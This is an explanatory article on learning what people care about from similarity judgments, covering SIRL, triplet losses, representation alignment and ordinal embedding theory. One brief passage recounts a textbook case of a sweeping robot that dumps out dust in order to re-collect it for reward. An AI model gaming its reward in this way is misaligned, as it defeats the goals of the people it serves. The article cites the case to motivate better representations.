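# Learning What People Care About from Similarity Judgments

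## What is a similarity judgment, and why ask for one?

A similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about which things are alike. Psychologists collect such answers to work out how people represent objects, sounds or words in their minds. Robotics researchers have begun to collect them to find out what a person pays attention to when judging a machine's behaviour. The machine shows someone three examples of behaviour, and the person picks the two that are most alike. After enough answers, the machine can estimate which aspects of behaviour matter to that person. It can then use ordinary questions about which behaviour is better to learn what the person wants.

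Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduce the idea in *SIRL*, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, their method for learning from such answers. Their example is a household robot that carries a mug of coffee to the table, past a laptop. Some mornings the owner wants the mug low over the table, because it is her favourite and a slip from a small height will not break it. On other mornings there is a hot meal on the table, and she wants plenty of clearance because the steam interferes with the robot's sensors. How close she wants the mug to the laptop also varies. A full mug should stay well away from it, but an espresso can go right beside it, which leaves the rest of the table free. Her preferences change from day to day, but they depend on the same two features, the mug's height above the table and its distance from the laptop.

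### States, features and rewards

A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. A trajectory is a sequence of states that records one complete behaviour, here one trip with the mug. In the simulated robot arm that Bobu, Liu and colleagues use, each state consists of 97 numbers and each trajectory has 21 states, so a single motion takes 2,037 numbers to describe.

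Almost none of those numbers matter to the owner directly. She cares about features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour, such as distance from the laptop. A representation (also called an embedding) is a function that turns a state or trajectory into a short list of numbers that one can use to build a reward. For the mug's owner, two numbers would be enough.

A reward function gives each state or trajectory a number for how good it is by a person's lights. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum of features:

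reward = w₁ × (height above the table) + w₂ × (distance from the laptop)

The weight w₁ is negative on a favourite-mug morning, because height is bad, and positive on a hot-meal morning. An espresso changes w₂ from positive to negative. In each case the features stay the same and only the weights change. The reason for the change may not appear in the robot's state, because its sensors may not distinguish a favourite mug from any other mug.

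People can give a robot information about a reward function in several ways. They can provide a demonstration, which is a trajectory that shows how the task should go. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator acts roughly to maximise it. In a preference query, a person sees two behaviours and says which is better, and preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to the answers. In a similarity query, a person sees three behaviours and says which two are most alike or, in a variant, which of two is more like the third, without judging how good any of them is.

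Suppose the robot arm carries a mug across a table three times. On trip A, it passes to the left of a laptop, with the mug low over the table. On trip B, it passes to the right, at the same distance from the laptop and also low. Trip C follows almost the same route across the table as A, but much higher. An owner who cares about height and distance from the laptop, but not which side the arm passes on, will pick A and B as the most similar pair, even though A and C follow almost the same path across the table. She will give the same answer every day. But if the robot asks whether A is better than C, she will say yes when it is carrying her favourite mug and no when there is a hot meal on the table.

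Bobu, Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that two behaviours seem similar to a person if and only if they are similar in the features that matter to her. This is a strong claim about human psychology, and the method's success depends largely on whether it is true.

### The trouble with learning everything at once

Engineers have traditionally chosen a robot's features. They write down a list, such as distance to the table and tilt of the cup, and the robot learns only the weights, which takes little data if the list is right. But *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) points out that nobody can write a complete list, and a missing feature can lead the robot to do the wrong thing. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeats a textbook example of a robot that sweeps floors and earns reward for the dust it collects. Its best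 strategy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because its representation includes dust collected but not dust added to the floor.

The modern alternative is to skip the list and train a neural network on raw states. The network must then learn both which features matter and how to weigh them from the same data, at the same time. Suppose the laptop stood at the left end of the table in every training example. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep to the right" then fit the data about equally well. If the network learns the second rule and someone moves the laptop to the right, the robot carries the coffee over it. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in new situations. More varied data would help, but few owners will supply enough of it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues say that good performance across a wide range of situations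 can take thousands of demonstrations for each task.

Similarity queries do not remove this trap by themselves. If the laptop never moves in the trips that people compare, their answers cannot separate the two patterns either. The advantage of similarity queries is that a person can draw on everything she ever cares about when she answers them. Data about one day's reward reflect that day's weights, so a feature with a weight near zero barely affects the data. A network trained on mornings when only height matters therefore learns little or nothing about the laptop, and will have to start again when the laptop matters too.

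Bobu and Peng therefore propose that the robot first ask for input meant to teach the representation, and only then for input that teaches a particular task. They argue that demonstrations are a poor source for the representation because people give them to show how to do a task, which conveys what matters in the task only indirectly.

Some methods ask the owner to name her features and teach them one by one, but people cannot always break down what they care about into parts they can name. Other methods don't ask users at all. In contrastive learning, a common way to train networks on images without human labels, a designer decides what counts as alike, usually by a rule such as "a picture and an altered copy of it". SIRL uses much the same training method but lets the user decide. This matters because a rule about appearances can treat two scenes as different when they differ only in ways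 nobody cares about.

### Why three items and not two

Any two trips with a mug are alike in some respects and different in others, so someone asked whether they are alike has to decide how alike is enough. There is no natural threshold, so each person has to invent one, and may not keep to it. *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons* (2023) describes this as an absolute decision, of a kind that people generally find hard. A person shown three items can instead pick the two that are most alike, which requires comparing similarities with one another but no threshold. There are three possible answers (A with B, A with C, or B with C), and choosing a pair is the same as naming the odd one out.

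Ratings on a scale have a related problem, since one person's seven out of ten is another's five. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011) gives this as a reason to prefer relative questions, which are also easier on the people answering them. It asks "is A more similar to B or to C?", which makes A an anchor. *VICE* (2022), which presents a statistical method for turning odd-one-out answers into a map of concepts, cautions that an anchor may steer the person towards its own most striking feature. If the mug is held at an odd tilt in trip A, she may compare B and C only on tilt. Without an anchor she has to consider all three pairs, so a single feature is less likely to determine her answer. This is plausible, but *VICE* acknowledges that it is speculation. SIRL uses the form without an anchor.

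There is some direct evidence for triplets. To measure how people perceive the visual elements of charts, Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) compared rating pairs, answering triplet questions, and arranging items in space by hand. Triplets gave the most consistent results, but they also took the most time and cost the most money.

People's judgments are consistent but not unanimous, however. When Tamuz and colleagues asked about letters of the alphabet ("is e more similar to i or to p?"), two randomly chosen people agreed 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement would be about the same if 70 per cent of people chose the same answer on each question. It was 65 per cent for pictures of floor tiles and 68 per cent for neckties.

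Triplets can also be ambiguous because an object can have several attributes, according to *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons*. Suppose trip A is low and close to the laptop, trip B is low and far from it, and trip C is high and far from it. B matches A in height and C in distance from the laptop. To say whether B is more like A or C, the owner has to decide which feature matters more, so the question still requires a kind of weighting that it was meant to avoid.

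### What it means for two representations to agree

Bobu, Peng and colleagues express this goal mathematically, starting from the fact that a person and a robot never perceive the world identically. As the world passes through a sequence of states $\mathbf{s}$, the person receives observations $\mathbf{o}_H$ through eyes and ears, and the robot receives observations $\mathbf{o}_R$ from cameras and joint sensors. Each reduces these observations to a representation, $\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)$ for the person and $\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)$ for the robot. The person answers based on $\phi_H$, but the robot interprets the answers as if they were based on $\phi_R$. When the two representations differ, the robot can infer the wrong reward even if the person answers honestly.

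Representation alignment is the degree to which the machine's representation captures the aspects of the world that the person uses to judge it. The task is to find the $\phi_R$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \left\lVert F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H) \right\rVert_2^2 \; - \; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

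Here $F$ is a matrix that estimates each number in the person's representation as a weighted sum of the numbers in the robot's. The squared distance measures how far off the estimate is, the sum adds up these errors over all sequences of states, and the minimum is the total error for the best matrix. The minus sign means that a smaller error gives higher alignment. In the last term, $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per number that the designer sets.

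The formula grew out of four desiderata:

- The representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task, so that the person's true reward is one that the robot can express. The recovery error measures how far it falls short.
- It should leave out irrelevant aspects, which are where spurious correlations get in. The penalty on dimension stands for this.
- Learning it should take little of the person's time and effort. This is why $F$ has to be linear: a few labelled examples can pin down a simple map, while an arbitrarily complicated one might need a great many.
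- People should be able to interpret it. No term in the formula covers this. The authors expect it to come almost for free once the map is known, since the robot can then show examples labelled with its own estimate of the person's representation. Someone still has to put those labels into a form that people understand.

In the mug example, suppose the owner's representation consists of height $h$ and laptop distance $l$. A robot that stores $h+l$ and $h-l$ has perfect alignment apart from the penalty for storing two numbers, because half their sum is $h$ and half their difference is $l$. A robot that stores $h$, $l$ and the distance to the window also recovers everything, but it scores lower because it is penalized for a third number. A robot that stores only $h$ is penalized for just one number, but no map can recover $l$ from it. A robot that stores $h$ and $l^2$ has all the information,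 but no weighted sum of the two gives $l$ exactly, so it loses points for being hard to read.

If the designer sets $\lambda$ too high, $h$ alone scores best, and the result leaves out a feature that the owner cares about. A robot might instead store height and left-right position. In a kitchen where the laptop always stands on the left, position is a good stand-in for laptop distance, and the dimension penalty doesn't help detect the substitution. The error shows up only because the sum includes kitchens where the laptop stands somewhere else. Summing over a wide range of kitchens seems to guard against spurious correlations at least as much as the penalty does.

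Nobody can compute such a sum over all possible states, or look up a person's $\phi_H$. Bobu, Peng and colleagues say they offer no practical way to solve the equation. They use it instead to judge methods that approximate a solution. After reviewing more than 100 papers this way, they conclude that better-structured representations improve alignment but always require more human effort. Similarity queries are meant to get more alignment from that effort, because they yield evidence about $\phi_H$ without requiring anyone to write down its values.

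### From neckties to robot arms

Triplet methods were first used on static objects. Tamuz and colleagues credit work from 2003, which pointed out that web search clicks could supply relative comparisons, and work from 2007, which learned similarities from randomly chosen triplets. Their own system picks each new question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far, and places every object as a point in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. It separated striped neckties from plain ones, and vowels from consonants. The vowel distinction is not in the pixels, and the system had no access to the pixels of any image because it received only an identification number for each one. It could not place a new object without asking crowd workers more questions, which cost about 15 cents per object.

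Cognitive scientists then used the method on a much larger scale. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes an odd-one-out task that draws on 1,854 everyday object concepts. *VICE* trained on about 1.5 million such answers, roughly 0.14 per cent of the billion or so possible triplets. It correctly predicted 64 per cent of answers on triplets outside the training data. Guessing would get 33 per cent, and the estimated maximum is 67 per cent because people disagree with each other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to ask only a small fraction of the possible questions.

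Researchers still use this method. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, from 2025, reports over 1.8 million judgments of photographs of materials, from which its authors derived 36 dimensions that people appear to use. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, also from 2025, uses triplets to bring neural networks for vision closer to human judgment. Its authors fit a linear map plus a constant shift from a network's representation to a space of human similarity, which is similar to the matrix $F$ above.

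Bobu, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour. They trained with a triplet loss, which pulls together the embeddings of items judged alike and pushes the odd one away by at least a set margin. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had used this loss before to build a general model of how people perceive trajectories. Trajectories take longer to compare than neckties, because a person has to watch three motions, and perhaps replay them, before answering. A robot also needs to evaluate motions that nobody has ever compared, so a fixed point for each item is of little use to it. SIRL instead trains a network that places any trajectory in the space, including one the robot is only considering.

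## How do similarity answers become a representation and then a reward?

SIRL first trains a representation on people's answers to similarity queries. It then freezes the representation and fits a reward function on top of it, using one person's answers to preference queries. The similarity stage takes a lot of human effort, but the representation can serve many people and tasks, so SIRL repeats only the preference stage for each new reward.

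### From three trajectories to a representation

The robot needs a set of trajectories to ask people about. In a small grid world, Bobu and colleagues could list every possible one. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so they drew 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and computed the shortest path between each pair. Shortest paths alone would give people few detours to compare, so they bent the paths by pushing up to three states in each one in random directions and spreading each push smoothly over the neighbouring states.

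The robot draws three of these trajectories at random, and a person picks the two that are most alike. The robot stores the answer as $(\xi_{P_1}, \xi_{P_2}, \xi_N)$, where the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi) stands for a trajectory, $P_1$ and $P_2$ mark the two the person picked (P for "positive"), and $N$ marks the third (N for "negative").

The representation is a neural network $\phi$. The numbers it gives for a trajectory are the coordinates of a point, so any two trajectories have a distance between them. SIRL uses the squared straight-line distance:

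$$d(\xi_1, \xi_2) = \lVert \phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2) \rVert_2^2$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one anchor $\xi_A$, one positive $\xi_P$ and one negative $\xi_N$, the triplet loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{trip}(\xi_A, \xi_P, \xi_N) = \max\big(d(\xi_A, \xi_P) - d(\xi_A, \xi_N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least $\alpha$. Without a margin, a network could reach zero loss by mapping every trajectory to the same point, which would be useless. With a margin of 1, doing so gives a loss of 1 for every triplet.

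This formula needs an anchor, but a person who picks the two most alike of three has not named one. SIRL therefore applies the loss twice to each answer, with each of the two alike trajectories taking a turn as the anchor, and adds up the results over all the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim}(\phi) = \sum_i \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{trip}(\xi^i_{P_1}, \xi^i_{P_2}, \xi^i_N) + \mathcal{L}_{trip}(\xi^i_{P_2}, \xi^i_{P_1}, \xi^i_N) \Big]$$

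Using only one anchor would leave some errors uncorrected. Suppose someone judges A and B to be more like each other than either is like C, and the network puts A at 0, B at 1 and C at 1.5 on a line. With A as the anchor, the loss is max(1 − 2.25 + 1, 0) = 0, even though B is closer to C than to A, which contradicts the answer. With B as the anchor, the loss is 1 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, and training will correct the error.

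### A worked example

In the earlier example of three trips with the mug, A and B pass on either side of the laptop with the mug low, and C follows A's route with the mug higher. Suppose the untrained network happens to place them at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1.2), where the first number represents the side and the second the height. The owner picks A and B as the most alike.

The squared distances are 1 between A and B, 1.44 between A and C, and 2.44 between B and C. With a margin of 1, the two terms are:

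- A as anchor: max(1 − 1.44 + 1, 0) = 0.56
- B as anchor: max(1 − 2.44 + 1, 0) = 0

A and B are already the closest pair, but C is not far enough from A to clear the margin. Training can fix this by moving B towards A, or C away from A, or both. If B moves to (0.5, 0), its squared distance from A falls to 0.25. The first term becomes max(0.25 − 1.44 + 1, 0) and the second becomes max(0.25 − 1.69 + 1, 0), so both are 0. The answer then has no further effect on training unless later changes bring the points back inside the margin.

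The gap between left and right has halved, and the gap in height is unchanged. The representation still encodes the side, and it would take more answers of this kind to shrink that gap further. In practice, the network cannot move B alone, because its weights affect every trajectory. A change that moves B will tend to move other trips that pass on the right, which is why the network can place trips that nobody has compared.

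### Fitting a reward on top

The robot now shows one person two trajectories at a time and asks which is better. It records $\ell = 1$ if she prefers $\xi_A$ and $\ell = 0$ if she prefers $\xi_B$. SIRL uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P_\theta(\xi_A \succ \xi_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ is the reward of the first trajectory, which the robot computes as $R_\theta(\phi(\xi_A))$, and $r_B$ is the reward of the second. $R_\theta$ is the reward function, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. To fit $\theta$, the robot minimises

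$$\mathcal{L}_{pref}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[ \ell^i \log P_\theta(\xi^i_A \succ \xi^i_B) + (1 - \ell^i) \log P_\theta(\xi^i_B \succ \xi^i_A) \Big]$$

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each answer, because $\ell$ is either 0 or 1. The loss is therefore large when the model gave a low probability to the person's choice.

Suppose the owner wants her favourite mug kept low, while her flatmate, who has a hot meal on the table, wants it high. Both use the trained embedding, which already captures height, so neither has to teach the robot that feature. The embedding places trip A at (0, 0) and trip C at (0, 1.2), and the reward is $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two numbers in the embedding. The owner prefers A to C. With both weights at zero, her answer has a probability of 50 per cent under the model, and the loss is 0.69. With $w_2 = -1$, A has a reward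 of 0 and C has −1.2, so the probability rises to 77 per cent and the loss falls to 0.26. The flatmate prefers C, and $w_2 = +1$ gives the same probability and loss for his answer.

The robot can't learn anything about $w_1$ by comparing A with C, because the two trips have the same first number. It would have to compare A with B as well. If neither person cares about the side, their answers should split about evenly and keep $w_1$ near zero.

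If the owner always prefers the lower trip, the loss keeps falling as $w_2$ becomes more negative, and the weight never settles. To deal with this, Bobu and colleagues penalize large predicted rewards. They also replace the weighted sum with a neural network with two hidden layers, so that the reward can represent preferences such as "closeness to the laptop is bad, but only within 30 centimetres".

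### Hinge loss or a model of the answer

The triplet loss is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line. It doesn't model how people choose their answers. The alternative is to model the probability of each answer given the distances, then find the embedding that makes the recorded answers most probable. Most such models are for the anchored question "is A more like B or like C?". Below, $\delta_{AB}$ is the squared distance between A and B, and $p$ is the probability that the person says B.

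van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, use a softmax over distances, which they call STE:

$$p = \frac{e^{-\delta_{AB}}}{e^{-\delta_{AB}} + e^{-\delta_{AC}}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{-\delta_{AB}}$ turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with closeness to A in place of reward. *What Matters to You?* (2023) also uses Bradley–Terry for triplets of robot videos. Adding the third pair to the denominator extends the softmax to a question without an anchor. For the starting positions in the worked example, the extended softmax would predict that 53 per cent of people pick A and B, 34 per cent A and C, and 13 per cent B and C.

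The crowd kernel of Tamuz and colleagues depends on the ratio of the distances instead of their difference:

$$p = \frac{\mu + \delta_{AC}}{2\mu + \delta_{AB} + \delta_{AC}}$$

The small positive number $\mu$ keeps the fit numerically stable. If $\mu$ is close to zero, squared distances of 1 and 2 give a probability of 67 per cent, and so do squared distances of 10 and 20. Tamuz and colleagues chose a ratio because many human perceptual systems are similarly insensitive to scale. STE gives 73 per cent for the first pair and over 99.99 per cent for the second.

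The same paper that introduced STE also proposes t-STE, which replaces the exponential with a function that falls off more slowly:

$$p = \frac{(1 + \delta_{AB}/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}}{(1 + \delta_{AB}/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2} + (1 + \delta_{AC}/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how slowly it falls. For a two-dimensional embedding, $\nu$ is usually set to 1, which simplifies the formula to $(1 + \delta_{AC})/(2 + \delta_{AB} + \delta_{AC})$, the crowd kernel with $\mu = 1$. *Learning Concept Embeddings* (2015) proves that the two methods are equivalent in two dimensions for certain settings, and describes this equivalence as previously unnoticed.

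The loss for the probabilistic models is $-\log p$. The table gives the loss for one anchored answer in three situations.

| Squared distance from the anchor to the item picked / the item rejected | Hinge, margin 1 | STE | Crowd kernel, μ = 0.1 | t-STE, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1.44 (near-tie) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 / 1.44 (embedding fits the answer) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
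| 9 / 1 (embedding contradicts the answer) | 9.00 | 8.00 | 2.23 | 1.79 |

The bottom row matters most for noise. If the person clicked the wrong button, that mistake has much more influence on the embedding under the hinge loss and STE than under the crowd kernel and t-STE. Van der Maaten and Weinberger describe STE's penalty for badly violated answers as nearly constant, but Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth (2016), in *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking*, object that the logarithm has no cap, so a few bad answers can dominate the total. Their objection is correct because the probability flattens out near zero but its logarithm does not. The penalty in t-STE has no cap either, but it grows much more slowly. When Amid and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of simulated triplets about handwritten digits, t-STE failed to produce a meaningful map, while the map from their own method, which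 caps the loss from any one triplet, hardly changed.

Another weakness of the hinge loss is that it recovers the majority's answer but not the size of the majority. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on whether A is more like B or C. For that triplet alone, the hinge loss with margin 1 is smallest when the two squared distances differ by exactly 1, and the same is true if people split 90 to 10. Under STE, the best difference is 0.41 for the 60–40 split and 2.20 for the 90–10 split, because the model predicts the observed percentages at those differences. The lost information could matter when people's agreement on many triplets is not far above chance.

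It is less clear that the choice matters much in practice. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, ran around 500 experiments with ten algorithms, using simulated answers about data whose true layout they knew. With little noise, a hinge loss on ordinary (not squared) distances matched or beat every other method. With moderate or high noise, it performed about as well as STE, t-STE and a version of the crowd kernel. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) found STE best at every noise level it tried, but its reported comparison covered STE, t-STE, the crowd kernel and an older hinge-based method, not the hinge method above.

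Another hope for t-STE was that it would group similar items better, because it keeps pulling alike items together after the embedding already fits the answer. On handwritten digits in two dimensions, van der Maaten and Weinberger found that all the methods predicted 63 to 66 per cent of new triplets. Yet the nearest neighbour of a digit image showed a different digit 66 per cent of the time under t-STE and over 80 per cent under the other methods. Vankadara and colleagues later found that STE did better than t-STE on this kind of measure in seven of ten datasets. The earlier result still shows that two embeddings can predict answers about equally well and arrange the items very differently.

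All of these tests gave each item its own point that could move freely. SIRL instead trains a network on trajectories and uses only the hinge loss, so it is unclear how much a probabilistic model would help there.

### How many numbers, and whether to freeze them

The designer has to decide how many numbers, or dimensions, the representation contains. Bobu and colleagues used six, although their simulated person cared about only four features. Some slack seems sensible, since in real use nobody knows the right number. With too few dimensions, some answers become impossible to satisfy. Amid and colleagues give the example of points spaced around a circle, which can't be laid out on a line without putting some neighbours far apart. More dimensions make the answers easier to fit, but the representation then takes more answers to determine. In the experiments of Vankadara and colleagues, the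 number of triplets needed for a good reconstruction grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. A practical approach is to try several sizes and keep the one that best predicts answers held back from training. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) did this for pictures of food and chose four dimensions.

A related choice is whether to represent a trajectory as one point or as a sequence of points. SIRL embeds the whole trajectory as one point, and its networks require every trajectory to have the same length. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) embeds each frame of a video separately and measures the distance between the resulting sequences.

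When preference answers arrive, the robot can keep the representation frozen or fine-tune it, letting the new answers change it too. SIRL did better frozen, while every other representation that Bobu and colleagues tested did better with fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that a few dozen answers about one task can make a good representation worse by pulling it towards whatever happens to predict those answers, whereas a poor representation needs to change. But if a frozen representation has lost the distance to the laptop, no reward function built on it can recover that distance, however many preferences the owner gives.

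Robotics researchers continue to use the freeze-then-fit design. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains one encoder on trajectories from all its users, freezes it, and fits a separate reward for each cluster of users, because any one user's labels are too few and too noisy. The encoder learns from unlabelled trajectories, and the paper acknowledges that nothing in them indicates which features to preserve. Similarity queries are one way to supply that information.

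### Starting from a network that has already learned something

Human answers are scarce and raw trajectories are plentiful, so one option is to train the network on raw trajectories first. This can be done with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. In SIRL, this sometimes helped in the simple grid world but made results worse for the robot arm. Many of the 2,037 numbers in the arm's input change together. An autoencoder reduces its error most by storing whatever helps rebuild most of those numbers, and the distance to a laptop may contribute very little.

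Pre-training alone can also work as well as fine-tuning on human answers. Löffler, Zanca and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings*, asked 18 people to compare five-second scenes from a German football match, drawn as the paths of the players and the ball. They first trained a network to reproduce the geometric distance between scenes, then fine-tuned a copy for each person with a triplet loss. For the most consistent two thirds of participants, fine-tuning raised accuracy on new triplets from about 69 to 74 per cent. For the least consistent third, the pre-trained network often did as well or better without fine-tuning, so very noisy answers may be better left out.

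This study came out before SIRL and already trained a network on people's comparisons of trajectories, so SIRL's novelty is probably in applying the idea to robot behaviour and building rewards on the result. Löffler and colleagues trained one model per person because a pilot with seven people suggested that ideas of similarity were highly individual, while SIRL pools everyone's answers into one representation.

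### Choosing which questions to ask

SIRL picks its triples at random, and Bobu and colleagues leave better ways of choosing them to future work. Random choice wastes some of the person's time, because the robot can already predict many of the answers. An active method uses the answers so far to choose the next triple.

The obvious rule is to ask whatever the robot is least sure about, but Tamuz and colleagues explain why this can fail. If three objects have nothing to do with one another, or are identical, people's answers will split evenly forever. A robot that seeks out 50–50 questions could keep returning to such triples and learn nothing. Canal and colleagues handle this with a method called InfoTuple, which chooses the question $Q$ that maximises

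$$H\big(R(Q) \mid r\big) - H\big(R(Q) \mid K, r\big)$$

$R(Q)$ is the person's answer, $r$ is the record of earlier answers, and $K$ is the true table of similarities between all the items. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is how uncertain the robot is about the answer now. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew $K$.

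If the robot considers both answers to a question equally likely, but the person would answer it the same way every time, the question is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the person would instead pick between the answers with equal probability, whatever the true similarities are, the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question whose answer the robot already predicts with 95 per cent confidence is worth at most 0.29 bits.

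Choosing which triples to ask about gives a useful but not dramatic reduction in the number of answers needed. On a mixture of pictures of ties, tiles and flags, Tamuz and colleagues needed 35 random triples per object, about 60 per cent more, to match what they got from 10 random and 12 chosen ones. They expected little benefit when the learner has very little data or a great deal. In simulation, Canal and colleagues' method beat both random choice and the crowd kernel's selection rule. It also beat random choice on pictures of food, for which they collected 192,000 answers from over 7,000 online workers. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) reduces the number of answers needed by also using what is already known about the items. That should suit robots, which always have the raw states.

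Getting more from each answer also saves effort. In the football study, people saw an anchor and eight other scenes and picked the one most like the anchor, which took them about ten seconds. Each choice implies that the chosen scene is closer to the anchor than the other seven are, so it produces seven triplets. InfoTuple did better than choosing questions at random here too, but it needed about six seconds to compute each new question, and several participants found the waiting tough. Tripling the number of triplets from 280 to 840 raised average accuracy only to about 74 per cent. Löffler and colleagues attribute this partly to people's inconsistent answers.

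*Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), which studies robot swarms, has people sort behaviours into classes. Sorting ten behaviours into two classes of five gives 100 triplets with a clear odd one out. However, sorting requires the absolute judgments that triplets were meant to avoid, and it treats all members of a class as equally alike.

These figures don't transfer directly to SIRL, because a person can take in nine still pictures at a glance but would have to watch nine robot motions. The active methods above also assume an anchor, so they would need a model of SIRL's three-way choice.

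### Who decides what counts as alike

*Improving through Interaction* (2026) lists several alternatives to similarity queries that researchers use to obtain a representation for reward learning, including autoencoders and contrastive learning. The preference stage works the same way whichever method produces $\phi$.

Self-supervised contrastive learning is the method most similar to SIRL, because it can train on the same kind of triplet. But a program makes the triplets, by cropping or recolouring a picture to get the positive and taking a different picture as the negative. This requires no human answers, so the network can train on millions of triplets.

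The designer's choice of alterations determines which differences the network is trained to ignore. If the program recolours pictures, the network learns to ignore colour. If it shifts them up and down, the network may learn to ignore the mug's height, which the owner cares about. The designer can just as easily leave out an alteration the network needs. The owner sees a trip past the left of the laptop and one past the right as alike, but cropping and recolouring never turn one into the other, so the network isn't trained to treat them as alike unless the designer also uses mirror images. Bobu and colleagues expect representations of this kind to contain too many distracting features.

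Similarity queries let the user make that decision, but they require hundreds of answers. Bobu and colleagues suggest using them alongside self-supervised learning. A designer's rules could first remove the differences that obviously don't matter, such as lighting, and people's answers could then refine what is left. How best to combine the two is unsettled, and the autoencoder's poor results on the robot arm suggest that starting from a bad representation can be worse than starting from scratch.

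## What can similarity answers determine, and what can they never determine?

If people answered every possible similarity query without error, the answers would show the robot how the distances between items compare, but not the distances themselves. Researchers call recovering positions from such comparisons ordinal embedding. With enough items, the comparisons determine almost the whole layout. They never determine which items are good, or which directions in the layout correspond to separate features such as height. This assumes that people's judgments behave like distances.

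### From comparisons to positions

Similarity answers about only a few items leave their positions loosely determined. For example, three trips with the mug might differ only in height, at 0, 10 and 30 centimetres above the table. The only real question is whether the middle trip is more like the lowest or the highest, and the owner says the lowest. If the robot places the outer trips at 0 and 30, it can place the middle one anywhere between 0 and 15 without contradicting her. Suppose a fourth trip is added at 19 centimetres. The trip at 10 is slightly closer to the new trip than to the one at 0, and the new answers narrow the range for the trip at 10 to between 7.5 and 15.

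Since the 1960s, researchers had conjectured that this freedom almost disappears when there are many items. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014) confirmed this in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proving that a large set of items has approximately one layout, up to a similarity transformation. Such a transformation can shift, rotate, mirror or evenly resize the layout, but it cannot bend it or stretch it in only one direction.

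The proof needs strong assumptions. The robot must know how every distance compares with every other, including distances between pairs with no item in common ("is A closer to B than C is to D?"). The items must also fill a connected region more and more densely as their number grows. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the result to three-item comparisons and to a wider range of regions. With four-item comparisons, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap left between items. Arias-Castro could not prove an equally good rate for three-item comparisons.

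When items fill a region completely, judgments of "closer" and "farther" can determine the proportions of the distances between them. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) sketches the reason. Suppose a second layout agrees with the first on every comparison. The second layout cannot tear the region apart, and the midpoint between two items must still be their midpoint, so straight lines stay straight. The layout can then only be stretched, and the stretch must be even because a lopsided one would make some equal distances unequal.

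A robot's trajectories may not fill a region in this way. If every high trajectory also stays far from the laptop, the trajectories lie along a line in the space of height and laptop distance. The answers can then determine the trajectories' positions along the line, but not how much of each difference comes from height. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) also points out that the existing results do not carry over immediately to points on a sphere. This matters for some neural networks, which put their embeddings on a sphere by scaling each one to length one.

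SIRL's queries also provide less information than the theorems assume. When the owner picks A and B as the most alike, the robot learns that the distance between A and B is the shortest of the three, but not which of the other two is shorter.

### How many answers it takes

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, found a minimum by counting. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the robot needs at least as many answers as it takes bits to single out one arrangement from all the possible ones. They add items one at a time. Once $k$ items are in place in $d$ dimensions, the next item can rank them by closeness in roughly

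$$\frac{k^{2d}}{2^d \, d!}$$

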